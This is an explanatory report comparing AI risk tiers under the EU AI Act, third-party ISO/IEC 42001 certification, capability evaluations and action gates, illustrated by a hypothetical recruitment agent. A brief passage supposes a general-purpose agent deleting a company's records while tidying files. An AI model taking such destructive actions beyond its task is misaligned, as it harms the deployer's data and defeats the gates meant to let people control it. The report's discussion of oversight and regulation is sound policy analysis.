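# Risk tiers, third-party certification and capability evaluation for AI: what each can and cannot check

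## What each instrument checks, when, and who verifies it

Governments and companies use four main instruments to decide what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do: legal risk tiers, third-party certification, capability evaluations and action gates. Each works as a gate, where something must pass a check before it may go ahead, but they apply to different things. Risk tiers apply to a use of AI, such as hiring, and certification applies to an organisation or a product. Capability evaluations apply to a trained model, which may underlie thousands of products. Action gates apply to a single step a running system is about to take.

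One law can contain more than one of these instruments. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, so a company that builds both can face two kinds of check.

### The four instruments

A risk tier is a legal category that determines which duties apply to a system, based mainly on what the system is for. The AI Act has four tiers. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices in the top tier, including social scoring, all of which are banned. The second tier, high-risk systems, carries the heaviest duties short of a ban. The Commission's examples include exam scoring, credit scoring and software that sorts CVs. The third tier has only transparency duties, and the Act does not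 regulate the fourth. High-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots.

The tier depends heavily on a system's "intended purpose". *Article 3* of the Act, published on the European Commission's site, defines this as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore supplies the first evidence of which tier the system belongs in. A high-risk system must then go through a conformity assessment, which shows whether it meets the legal requirements.

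Third-party certification comes from product and management standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so companies must get them from a separate certification body. Accreditation is formal recognition of that certification body by another independent body. ISO notes that certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries. Elsewhere, companies seek it to win customers' trust. Where EU law requires an outside assessor, that assessor is a notified body designated by a member state.

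A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Here the term mainly means pre-release tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds. Human uplift testing measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Controllability testing examines whether people can stop or override a system. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A developer may compare the results with a capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt.

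Action gates check the actions of AI agents, which the glossary of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines as systems that plan and execute multi-step tasks and use tools with relatively little human intervention. A gate intercepts each action the agent proposes, such as a payment or a command to delete a file, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person before it takes effect. The check may be a fixed rule, a second AI model or a human reviewer. Action gates apply while a model is in use, unlike most existing regulation of powerful models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the legal thresholds based on computing power and found that all of them attach duties to the training of a model and none to its later use.

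### A recruitment agent and the parties around it

Suppose a software firm sells employers a recruitment agent built on a frontier model rented from an AI laboratory. The agent ranks job applicants, emails them and edits the employer's personnel database.

The software firm is the provider of this system, since it develops the agent and puts it on the market under its own name. The laboratory is the provider of the model. An employer that uses the agent in its own work is the deployer. Ansari stresses that once a model is in use, the company that trained it is often not the company that runs it, and the person typing requests is usually someone else.

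A national market surveillance authority would normally supervise the software firm. If the laboratory sold the recruitment agent itself, the European Commission's AI Office would supervise the laboratory instead. The 2026 amendment, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, gives that office exclusive competence over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A certifier would also be involved if the firm sought a certificate, as would an outside evaluator, either a private company or a government institute, if the laboratory let one test its model.

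Each instrument would look at a different part of this arrangement:

- The risk tier depends on the agent's purpose, and ranking people for jobs is a high-risk use whatever model runs underneath.
- A certifier would look at whether the software firm, or the agent as a product, meets a published standard.
- A capability evaluation would look at the laboratory's model and its dangerous abilities, most of which have no connection with hiring.
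- An action gate would look at each email and each database edit just before it takes effect.

The table compares the instruments in general terms. Its first row describes the EU's high-risk tier.

| Instrument | What it gates | What triggers the check | When it happens | Who verifies | What follows from failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | A use of AI | A provider plans to market a system for a listed use or as part of a regulated product | Before sale or first use, and again after a substantial modification | The provider itself for most listed uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and some products | The provider may not lawfully market the system; authorities can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
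| Third-party certification | An organisation or a product | The company applies, often because a customer, contract or law demands it | Before the certifier issues the certificate, and again at renewal | An independent certification body, under an accreditation body | No certificate, or loss of an existing one; legal effects only where a law or contract requires certification |
| Capability evaluation | A model | A developer has a new or markedly more capable model, or the model meets a legal criterion | Chiefly before release, sometimes during training or after release | Usually the developer; sometimes a government institute or private evaluator | Extra safeguards, delay or a halt, if the developer's policy or the law provides for them |
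| Action gate | A single action | An agent proposes an action that the gate covers | While the agent works, before the action takes effect | Software or a person, normally under the control of the agent's provider or deployer | The gate blocks the action or refers it to a person; the agent may carry on with other steps |

Unlike most tests, a capability evaluation is reassuring when the model does badly. If a model does well on a test of weapons knowledge, for example, the developer has to act.

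### Where the regulated party checks itself

In three of the four rows, the verifier can be the very company that the check is meant to constrain.

The software firm that makes the recruitment agent checks its own compliance. Employment falls within points 2 to 8 of Annex III, and for those points the rule on the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires "internal control", a procedure with no notified body. The firm confirms that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and then checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. The 2026 amendment rewrote the paragraph on regulated products but did not change this rule.

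Providers of biometric systems follow a different rule. They may choose between internal control and a notified body if they have fully applied the official European standards or, where applicable, the European Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to other listed uses, including hiring, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the assessments.

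Model developers likewise run most capability evaluations on their own models. The AI Act requires evaluation of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status that the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Schwab and colleagues note that the technical rules do not require a third party even for these models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models from outside, but it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

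The business that sells or uses an agent typically writes the rules for its action gate and keeps the log. For example, an employer could set its recruitment agent to ask a manager before deleting any personnel record, and no outsider would have to check whether the setting was on.

Only certification has an independent verifier by definition. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow an independent third party, with some overlap where an instrument offers a choice. Third parties tend to be involved at certification or conformity assessment and seldom during development. The arrangements for involving them often come from older regimes. The Dubai International Financial Centre, for example, built its certification scheme on powers its data protection commissioner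 already had.

### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

Companies and laws often use these four words interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the first three separately.

Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For the recruitment agent, an evaluator might submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a male or female name and record how often the rankings differ. The result is a measurement, and someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

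Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. If the software firm says that a person reviews every rejection before the email goes out, a verifier could compare the review log with the outgoing mail. The claim may be true even if the rankings are poor, because this check does not assess their quality.

An audit is wider and can include both measuring and confirming. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance about them. For frontier developers, they propose audits that also require the auditor to be an independent third party with deep access to information the company does not publish. They regard public disclosure alone as insufficient and object to companies "checking their own homework". Their four AI Assurance Levels grade how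 much an audit takes on trust.

Certification ends in a decision and a formal statement. *Attestation*, a page from the European data infrastructure project Gaia-X, reproduces the definition in ISO/IEC 17000:2020, the international vocabulary for this field. Attestation means issuing a statement that someone has shown they meet specified requirements. It is called declaration when a company makes the statement about itself and certification when an independent body makes it. According to the entry, the statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

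High-risk AI systems in the EU carry the CE marking, which the European Commission defines as the provider's own indication that the system conforms. On the recruitment agent, the marking would be a declaration based on the provider's internal control. A buyer could easily miss this, because many people read the CE marking on a toy or a medical device as a seal of outside approval.

Legislators are partly responsible for blurring evaluation and verification. Schwab and colleagues class capability tests, safety tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as evaluation, and conformity assessment, certification, audit and attestation as verification. But they had to count the two groups as one area because legal texts so often treat them together. Those texts name sixteen distinct mechanisms. Safety testing is the most common, with 21 provisions, while human uplift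 testing appears only twice in the sample. The great majority of the safety testing provisions don't state a threshold, a benchmark or what would count as failure.

### How often governments combine the instruments

The same mapping is the best available evidence on how governments combine these checks, though the evidence is indirect. Schwab and colleagues covered the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, as their rules stood on 30 July 2026. They left out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, and counted only rules relevant to general-purpose AI. They sorted the rules into their own areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions with monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. Prohibitions correspond roughly to the top risk tier. Capability evaluation and certification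 fall under a single area, and no area covers action gates.

By that count, most governments combine the instruments. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas and eleven have them in all four, although only five have more than one provision in every area. Far fewer governments combine the instruments in binding law. Only 22 per cent of all the provisions are legally binding, and the EU is the only jurisdiction with binding rules in all four areas that apply to AI generally rather than to one sector.

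The gap is clearest in evaluation and verification, where six of the 136 provisions are binding. Two of those six, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, require developers to have their models evaluated. The other 130 provisions are guidance, strategy or bills that have not yet passed.

The EU's high-risk classification, which depends on how a system is used, has spread to other jurisdictions, but only South Korea has adopted anything like the EU's separate classification of general-purpose models. As a result, many duties fall on deployers, who put systems to use. Of the evaluation and verification provisions, 43 apply to deployers and 40 to providers. In the recruitment example, this shifts attention from the laboratory towards the employer.

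Rules that resemble action gates are rare and mostly recent. India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the Australian state of New South Wales mentions real-time kill switches in the assessment framework that its government agencies must use. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, surveyed a different sample of 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for a group of indicators that includes "permission constraints, and deployment control capacity". That group is broader than action gating, and neither survey counts how many governments require each of an agent's actions to pass a check.

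## Sorting AI systems into risk tiers and enforcing the duties

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law that sorts AI systems into risk tiers. A company finds its system's tier by working through several legal tests in turn, usually with no official involved. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows those tests as amended in July 2026.

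### The tests, in order

The company first checks whether the Act applies. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It covers anyone who puts such a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. The Act exempts systems made only for military, defence or national security purposes and systems developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or subject to the bans or the transparency rules. The Act covers the recruitment agent because it uses inference to rank people and employers in the EU use it.

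Article 5 now contains ten lettered prohibitions, although the Commission's overview counts nine. Besides social scoring, they cover the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The 2026 amendment added bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. No prohibition covers the recruitment agent as described, but if the firm added a module that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the system would probably be prohibited.

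Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Section A of the annex includes toys, lifts, medical devices and radio equipment. For the products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the AI requirements must come through each sector's own rules. The amendment moved machinery into Section B, so the Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

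The amended definition of "safety component" covers a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. New paragraphs exclude systems that serve only convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that predicts which floor a lift should wait at would probably fall outside the definition, while software that stops the doors closing on someone would fall within it. The recruitment agent is not part of any such product, so Article 6(1) does not apply to it.

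Article 6(2) refers to Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas. The entries are quite specific. They include credit scoring but not financial fraud detection, and software for influencing voters but not tools for organising a campaign's logistics. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The recruitment agent evaluates candidates, so it is on the list.

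### The exception that providers grant themselves

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk tier. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it applies where any one of these conditions holds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
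- It does preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. The recruitment agent profiles every applicant, so it stays high-risk. If the same firm also sold a tool that only converts CVs into a standard layout, it could plausibly claim that the tool performs a narrow procedural task and so carries none of the high-risk duties.

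Nobody has to approve that claim. The provider writes down its assessment before the tool goes on sale, registers the tool in an EU database, and gives the assessment to a national authority on request. The European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), reduced the information such a registration must contain, though its preamble still describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The database entry is the only notice an authority automatically gets that a company has used the exception.

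### Transparency duties alongside the tiers

A high-risk system can also have the transparency duties in Article 50, which depend on what the system does, although the Act is usually pictured as a pyramid with each system on one level. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them.

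The recruitment agent writes to applicants, so it must be clear to them that the messages come from an AI system. The emails probably also need machine-readable marking, because an agent that composes whole messages does more than the standard editing assistance that is exempt. These duties already apply. The amendment gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking output.

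The agent is therefore high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, and transparency duties also apply. The laboratory that supplies the underlying model has separate duties for general-purpose models. These duties apply whether or not the model is used for hiring.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

The software firm must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, to identify and address known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the firm must examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also write technical documentation, build in logging, give employers usable instructions, and design the agent so that a person can oversee it. The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

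The firm may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health status to test the rankings for bias, but data protection law restricts the use of that information. Article 4a, which the amendment added in place of a narrower rule, permits this use if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The firm must secure the information, must not pass it to others, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. The permission now also covers deployers, so an employer could run its own check.

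The firm also depends on the laboratory to tell it about the model's weaknesses, which it cannot otherwise describe. Article 25(4) requires the supplier (here, the laboratory) and the provider (the firm) to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A small software firm may have little power to negotiate those terms with a large AI laboratory.

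After the sale, the firm must monitor how the agent performs, report serious incidents, and correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent if it breaches the Act. The firm must also keep the documentation for ten years and any logs under its control for at least six months. Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form, which outside assessors must accept.

Few of these duties set a numerical limit. The firm must test the agent against metrics and thresholds it has defined beforehand, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable". The Act does not set a maximum error rate for a hiring tool or a maximum gap between the scores of men and women. Official European standards are supposed to supply much of that detail. Without them, the firm both sets the thresholds and judges whether the agent meets them.

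### The two conformity routes

Before selling the agent, the firm must carry out a conformity assessment under Article 43. Hiring systems are assessed through internal control, which means the firm does the checking itself. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE marking and registers the system.

A notified body would do much more. Under Annex VII, it assesses the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can ask for further evidence, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and get full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can get access to the trained model only after exhausting all other reasonable means. After approval, it carries out periodic audits. Its certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products, and it can suspend or withdraw them.

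The table shows which route applies where.

| Area | Examples | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied the official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, water or electricity supply | The provider |
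| Education | Admissions, exam scoring, detecting cheating | The provider |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring workers | The provider |
| Essential services | Benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, emergency calls | The provider |
| Law enforcement | Assessing evidence, predicting reoffending | The provider |
| Migration and borders | Assessing asylum or visa applications | The provider |
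| Justice and elections | Assisting judges, influencing voters | The provider |
| Regulated products | Medical devices, lifts, toys | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body |

Providers always assess themselves in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, and may do so in the eighth under certain conditions.

Even the last row contains some self-assessment, because several product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they have followed official standards for the product. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that a manufacturer keeps this option after adding a high-risk AI system, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the AI. Article 6(1) is easy to misread on this point, because a product's AI counts as high-risk only if the product is of a type that requires outside assessment.

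A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The obvious example for the recruitment agent is a new version of the laboratory's model, which could rank applicants differently even if the software firm has not changed its own code. The firm would have to judge whether the new model affected compliance, and if it decided that it did not, no outsider would routinely review that decision.

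### How well companies classify their own systems

A company must put its system in the right tier before it can self-assess, and the available evidence suggests that many find this hard.

The appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, made the first sizeable attempt to measure the problem in 2023, when it applied the draft Act to 106 AI systems used in companies. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk but could not classify the other 40 per cent, so the true high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The sample did not represent the whole market, and the final Act differs from the drafts, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. They still show that much of the uncertainty came from the legal text, because the people classifying the systems had studied it.

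*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) tested the final Act on people who would have to apply it at work. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, turned the classification rules into a web tool with questions on scope, prohibited practices, regulated products, listed uses, the Article 6(3) exception and transparency. Two legal experts checked the questions. The 78 participants all worked for one global company with more than 100,000 employees.

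Eleven participants classified a real AI project while at least two researchers watched. The projects included software that looks for fights in live video from trains and software that estimates the voltage in local electricity grids. The other 67 used the classification tool on their own, and it recorded which help buttons they pressed.

Some participants could not tell whether they had an AI system. The term "safety component" caused more trouble, partly because the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation defined it differently. An engineer who knew the machinery definition could use it for the AI Act and misclassify the system without noticing. Participants also had to know whether any of 20 EU product laws applied to their system and, if so, whether that law required an outside assessment. Schnitzer and colleagues concluded that this was far more legal detail than most practitioners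 could reasonably know. Of the 67 people working alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the question about product laws.

Several participants made the opposite error when asked about prohibited practices. They thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what they intended it for, which often led them to the wrong answer. Participants with clearly defined projects were more confident than those whose systems had many functions or were still in development.

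People opened definitions and worked examples more than any other help. Only 9 per cent pressed the button for an expert's contact details, yet the availability of an expert scored highest in the questionnaire, probably because most people did not need an expert but those who did valued one greatly. Half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool by themselves, though these participants had been able to ask the researchers for clarification along the way.

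The study gives no overall error rate. Its results come from logs, observation and opinions, and calculating a rate would have required an agreed correct answer for all 78 systems. Employees of a company with its own legal experts may also differ from a start-up's founders, but the participants worked without those experts' help, which Schnitzer and colleagues argue resembles conditions in smaller firms. The study does show where mistakes are likely. A provider of a single-purpose hiring tool should have little trouble finding the entry in Annex III, while a maker of industrial equipment or a tool with many functions is much more likely to misclassify its system.

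### What the Commission's guidelines settle

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months late. They explain how the Commission interprets the main concepts, for both market surveillance authorities and companies. According to *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, they cover the definition of an AI system, intended purpose, human involvement, complex or agentic systems, and the Article 6(3) exception. Practitioners had trouble with many of these topics, and the help they looked for most was worked examples.

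The guidelines are not final, however. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by a compliance software company, reports that the consultation was open until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, there was no public report of its adoption. The amended definition of "safety component" became law only after the consultation closed, so the final text will have to account for it.

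The guidelines will still not be binding once adopted. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the part on general principles, states that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines may still have considerable practical effect. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading and advises any company that departs from it to document its reasons.

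### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

According to its preamble, the duties were delayed because the official standards were late, as were the common specifications and guidance that could have been used instead. Member states had also been slow to set up conformity assessment arrangements and the national authorities that enforce the Act. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would not have justified the extra costs to companies.

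These delays made one another worse. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, it may later have to defend the pass mark it chose. If neither a standard nor a common specification exists, every provider of a biometric system needs a notified body, and member states cannot designate notified bodies until they have set up the authorities responsible for designating them.

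The amendment is meant to increase the supply of assessors. A body that already assesses medical devices, for example, can apply once for both that field and AI, if the product law provides for a single application. Bodies approved under product laws may also assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if they have already been checked against certain requirements of the AI Act, including independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This temporary power is due to end about six months before the duties for products begin, so it mainly helps manufacturers who want an early assessment. New codes will record which kinds of AI each body is competent to assess.

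Whether the extra time will be enough depends on unfinished work. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, which leaves providers of listed systems three months to use it. Guidance on AI in regulated products is due by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties it explains take effect.

The delay also affects systems sold before the duties start. If at least one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before then, the provider can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The software firm could launch its recruitment agent in November 2027 and sell that version for years. A significant redesign would make the full duties apply, which gives the firm some reason to keep the old design. Agents change so often that their exemption may not last long, but a simple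 CV filter could stay exempt for a long time.

### Who enforces the Act

Enforcement mostly happens after a product is on sale. A national market surveillance authority can demand the documents showing that a system meets the requirements, obtain the system's logs, and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the authority suspects that a provider wrongly relied on the Article 6(3) exception, it can evaluate the system and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the duties. Maximum fines are €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of the high-risk duties.

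The Commission's AI Office has comparable powers over the systems it supervises. If a national authority asks it to act on such a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The European Parliament and Council called on the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent technical staff to do this work within a reasonable time.

The high-risk tier has no enforcement record because its duties do not apply yet. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules on penalties since August 2025. But in July 2026 the amending law still cited the late establishment of national authorities as a reason for delay, so for much of that period some countries had no fully working enforcer. Evidence on whether companies obey use-based rules has to come from elsewhere.

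### New York, South Korea and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates the same kind of product as the recruitment agent, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish poor results and keep using the tool.

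For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs did not count, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output carries more weight than any other factor or can overrule a human decision. Employers make that judgement themselves and do not have to tell anyone. The title refers to the resulting problem that outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

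The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right place.

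This is the best evidence available on how a use-based AI rule works in practice, and it is discouraging. However, it comes from one city and a law with small fines, up to $1,500 for a repeat violation. The EU's authorities can impose far larger penalties and do not have to wait for a complaint. The EU's database also gives inspectors a list of Article 6(3) claims to check, but it will not include providers that never considered the Act or that decided their product was not on the Annex III list at all. Rejected applicants in Europe are also unlikely to complain if they do not know that an algorithm ranked them, so the notices to candidates are more important than they look.

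South Korea's Framework Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, a category that is the closest national equivalent to the EU's high-risk tier. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. It is too early, and enforcement has so far been too light, to tell whether companies classify their systems correctly.

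In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI that makes consequential decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the legislature postponed it in August 2025. Colorado and the EU both found it easier to agree on a list of sensitive uses than to get companies and regulators ready for the duties attached to those uses.

### Whether a list of uses tracks risk

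The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, but a company classifies its system by looking for the use on a list, without estimating either. A CV filter is therefore high-risk even at a firm that hires three people a year. A companion chatbot used by millions of lonely teenagers matches no entry in Annex III and may have only transparency duties.

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Martin Ebers objects that the EU AI Act uses closed categories fixed in advance, rests on little empirical evidence about harm, and does not weigh risks against benefits. The categories can also be unclear even within a single field. Schnitzer and colleagues cite a study of biometric identification in which some systems did not fit clearly into one category.

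Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III's list of high-risk uses, and the factors it must consider are much closer to a real risk assessment. They include how widely people use the system, how autonomously it acts, whether a person can override it, how dependent people are on the result, and whether the harm can be reversed. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Covering a harmful use outside them, such as the companion chatbot, would require new legislation. Providers also don't apply these factors to their own systems, except loosely through the Article 6(3) exception.

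General-purpose agents are a harder problem because the tier depends on the purpose the provider declares. Suppose a company sells an office agent that can read files, send messages and run software, and its terms forbid any use in hiring. The agent is not high-risk. If an employer then sets it to rank job applicants, the employer has changed its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the attached duties. Normally the original company would have to supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give technical access. Under Article 25(2), it does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the agent into a high-risk system, so the duties fall on the employer, which knows less than the company about how the agent works.

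An agent can also do serious damage without performing any use listed in Annex III. For example, it might delete a company's records while tidying up files, without scoring, selecting or assessing anyone. The annex focuses on decisions about people and covers little of what a system might do with access to other software.

Lawmakers have already gone beyond declared purpose in the new ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images. The ban covers systems intended to make such images, as well as any system for which they are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. The provider of a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by leaving this use out of its sales material. The European Parliament and Council list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. A similar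 rule for agents would depend on what damage an agent could foreseeably do and what its provider had done to prevent it. Such a rule would be harder to apply than a list of uses, since companies and authorities would argue over what counts as foreseeable and adequate.

Defenders of the tiers can point to people whom no other instrument protects. A small model trained on one company's past hiring decisions cannot help anyone build a weapon or break into a network, so it would pass every test for dangerous capabilities. It could still reject qualified women for years because the company used to hire men. Credit scores, benefit decisions and exam marks raise the same concern. The harm to each person may be modest compared with a catastrophe, but it affects many people, and they seldom learn how the decision was made. A rule based on how a system is used covers these systems however simple they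 are.

That defence is convincing for single-purpose systems, where the provider knows the use and the people at risk are easy to identify. It does not justify the list for general-purpose agents, whose risk depends more on what they can access and do than on what their makers call them. In both cases, protection depends on enforcement. New York City already has a law for job applicants in this situation, but for most of the law's existence the city could not identify which employers it applied to.

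## Certifying a company or product through an outside body

A certifier decides whether a company or product meets a published standard, whereas the outside audit required by New York City's hiring law has no pass mark. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning an organisation's policies, objectives and processes for providing, developing or using AI.

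### From choosing a standard to holding a certificate

If the software firm behind the recruitment agent wants a certificate, it first chooses a standard, though its customers often decide which one. Microsoft, for example, requires some suppliers to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*.

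The firm then writes a scope statement defining what the certificate will cover. This could be the whole company or only the people and processes behind the recruitment agent. Large companies tend to list particular products. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, obtained a certificate in November 2024 that covered Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Microsoft describes audits of 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. A customer who sees "ISO 42001 certified" on a supplier's website therefore needs to check whether the scope includes the product on offer.

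Next the company builds its management system and collects evidence that people follow it, such as a register of known risks, bias test results and a record of who approved each release. In *The 8 steps to certification*, the certification body DNV tells companies to carry out internal audits and a senior management review before the certifier arrives. DNV expects the work to be easier for a company that already has a certified quality or information security system.

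The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes the two stages of the certifier's audit. Stage 1 covers the management system's documents and design, and Stage 2 covers how well the system works in practice. At the software firm, a Stage 1 auditor would read the procedure for testing the agent's rankings for bias. A Stage 2 auditor might pick three past releases, ask for the test results and interview the person who approved them. The consultancy Elevate Consult estimates that Stage 1 takes one or two days and Stage 2 takes several days, depending on the scope.

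If the firm passes, its certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. The certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, or narrow its scope.

### Who checks the certifier

Accreditation bodies check whether certifiers are competent. BSI, the British standards body, also certifies companies. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists three BSI accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, from the American body ANAB, the Dutch RvA and the British UKAS.

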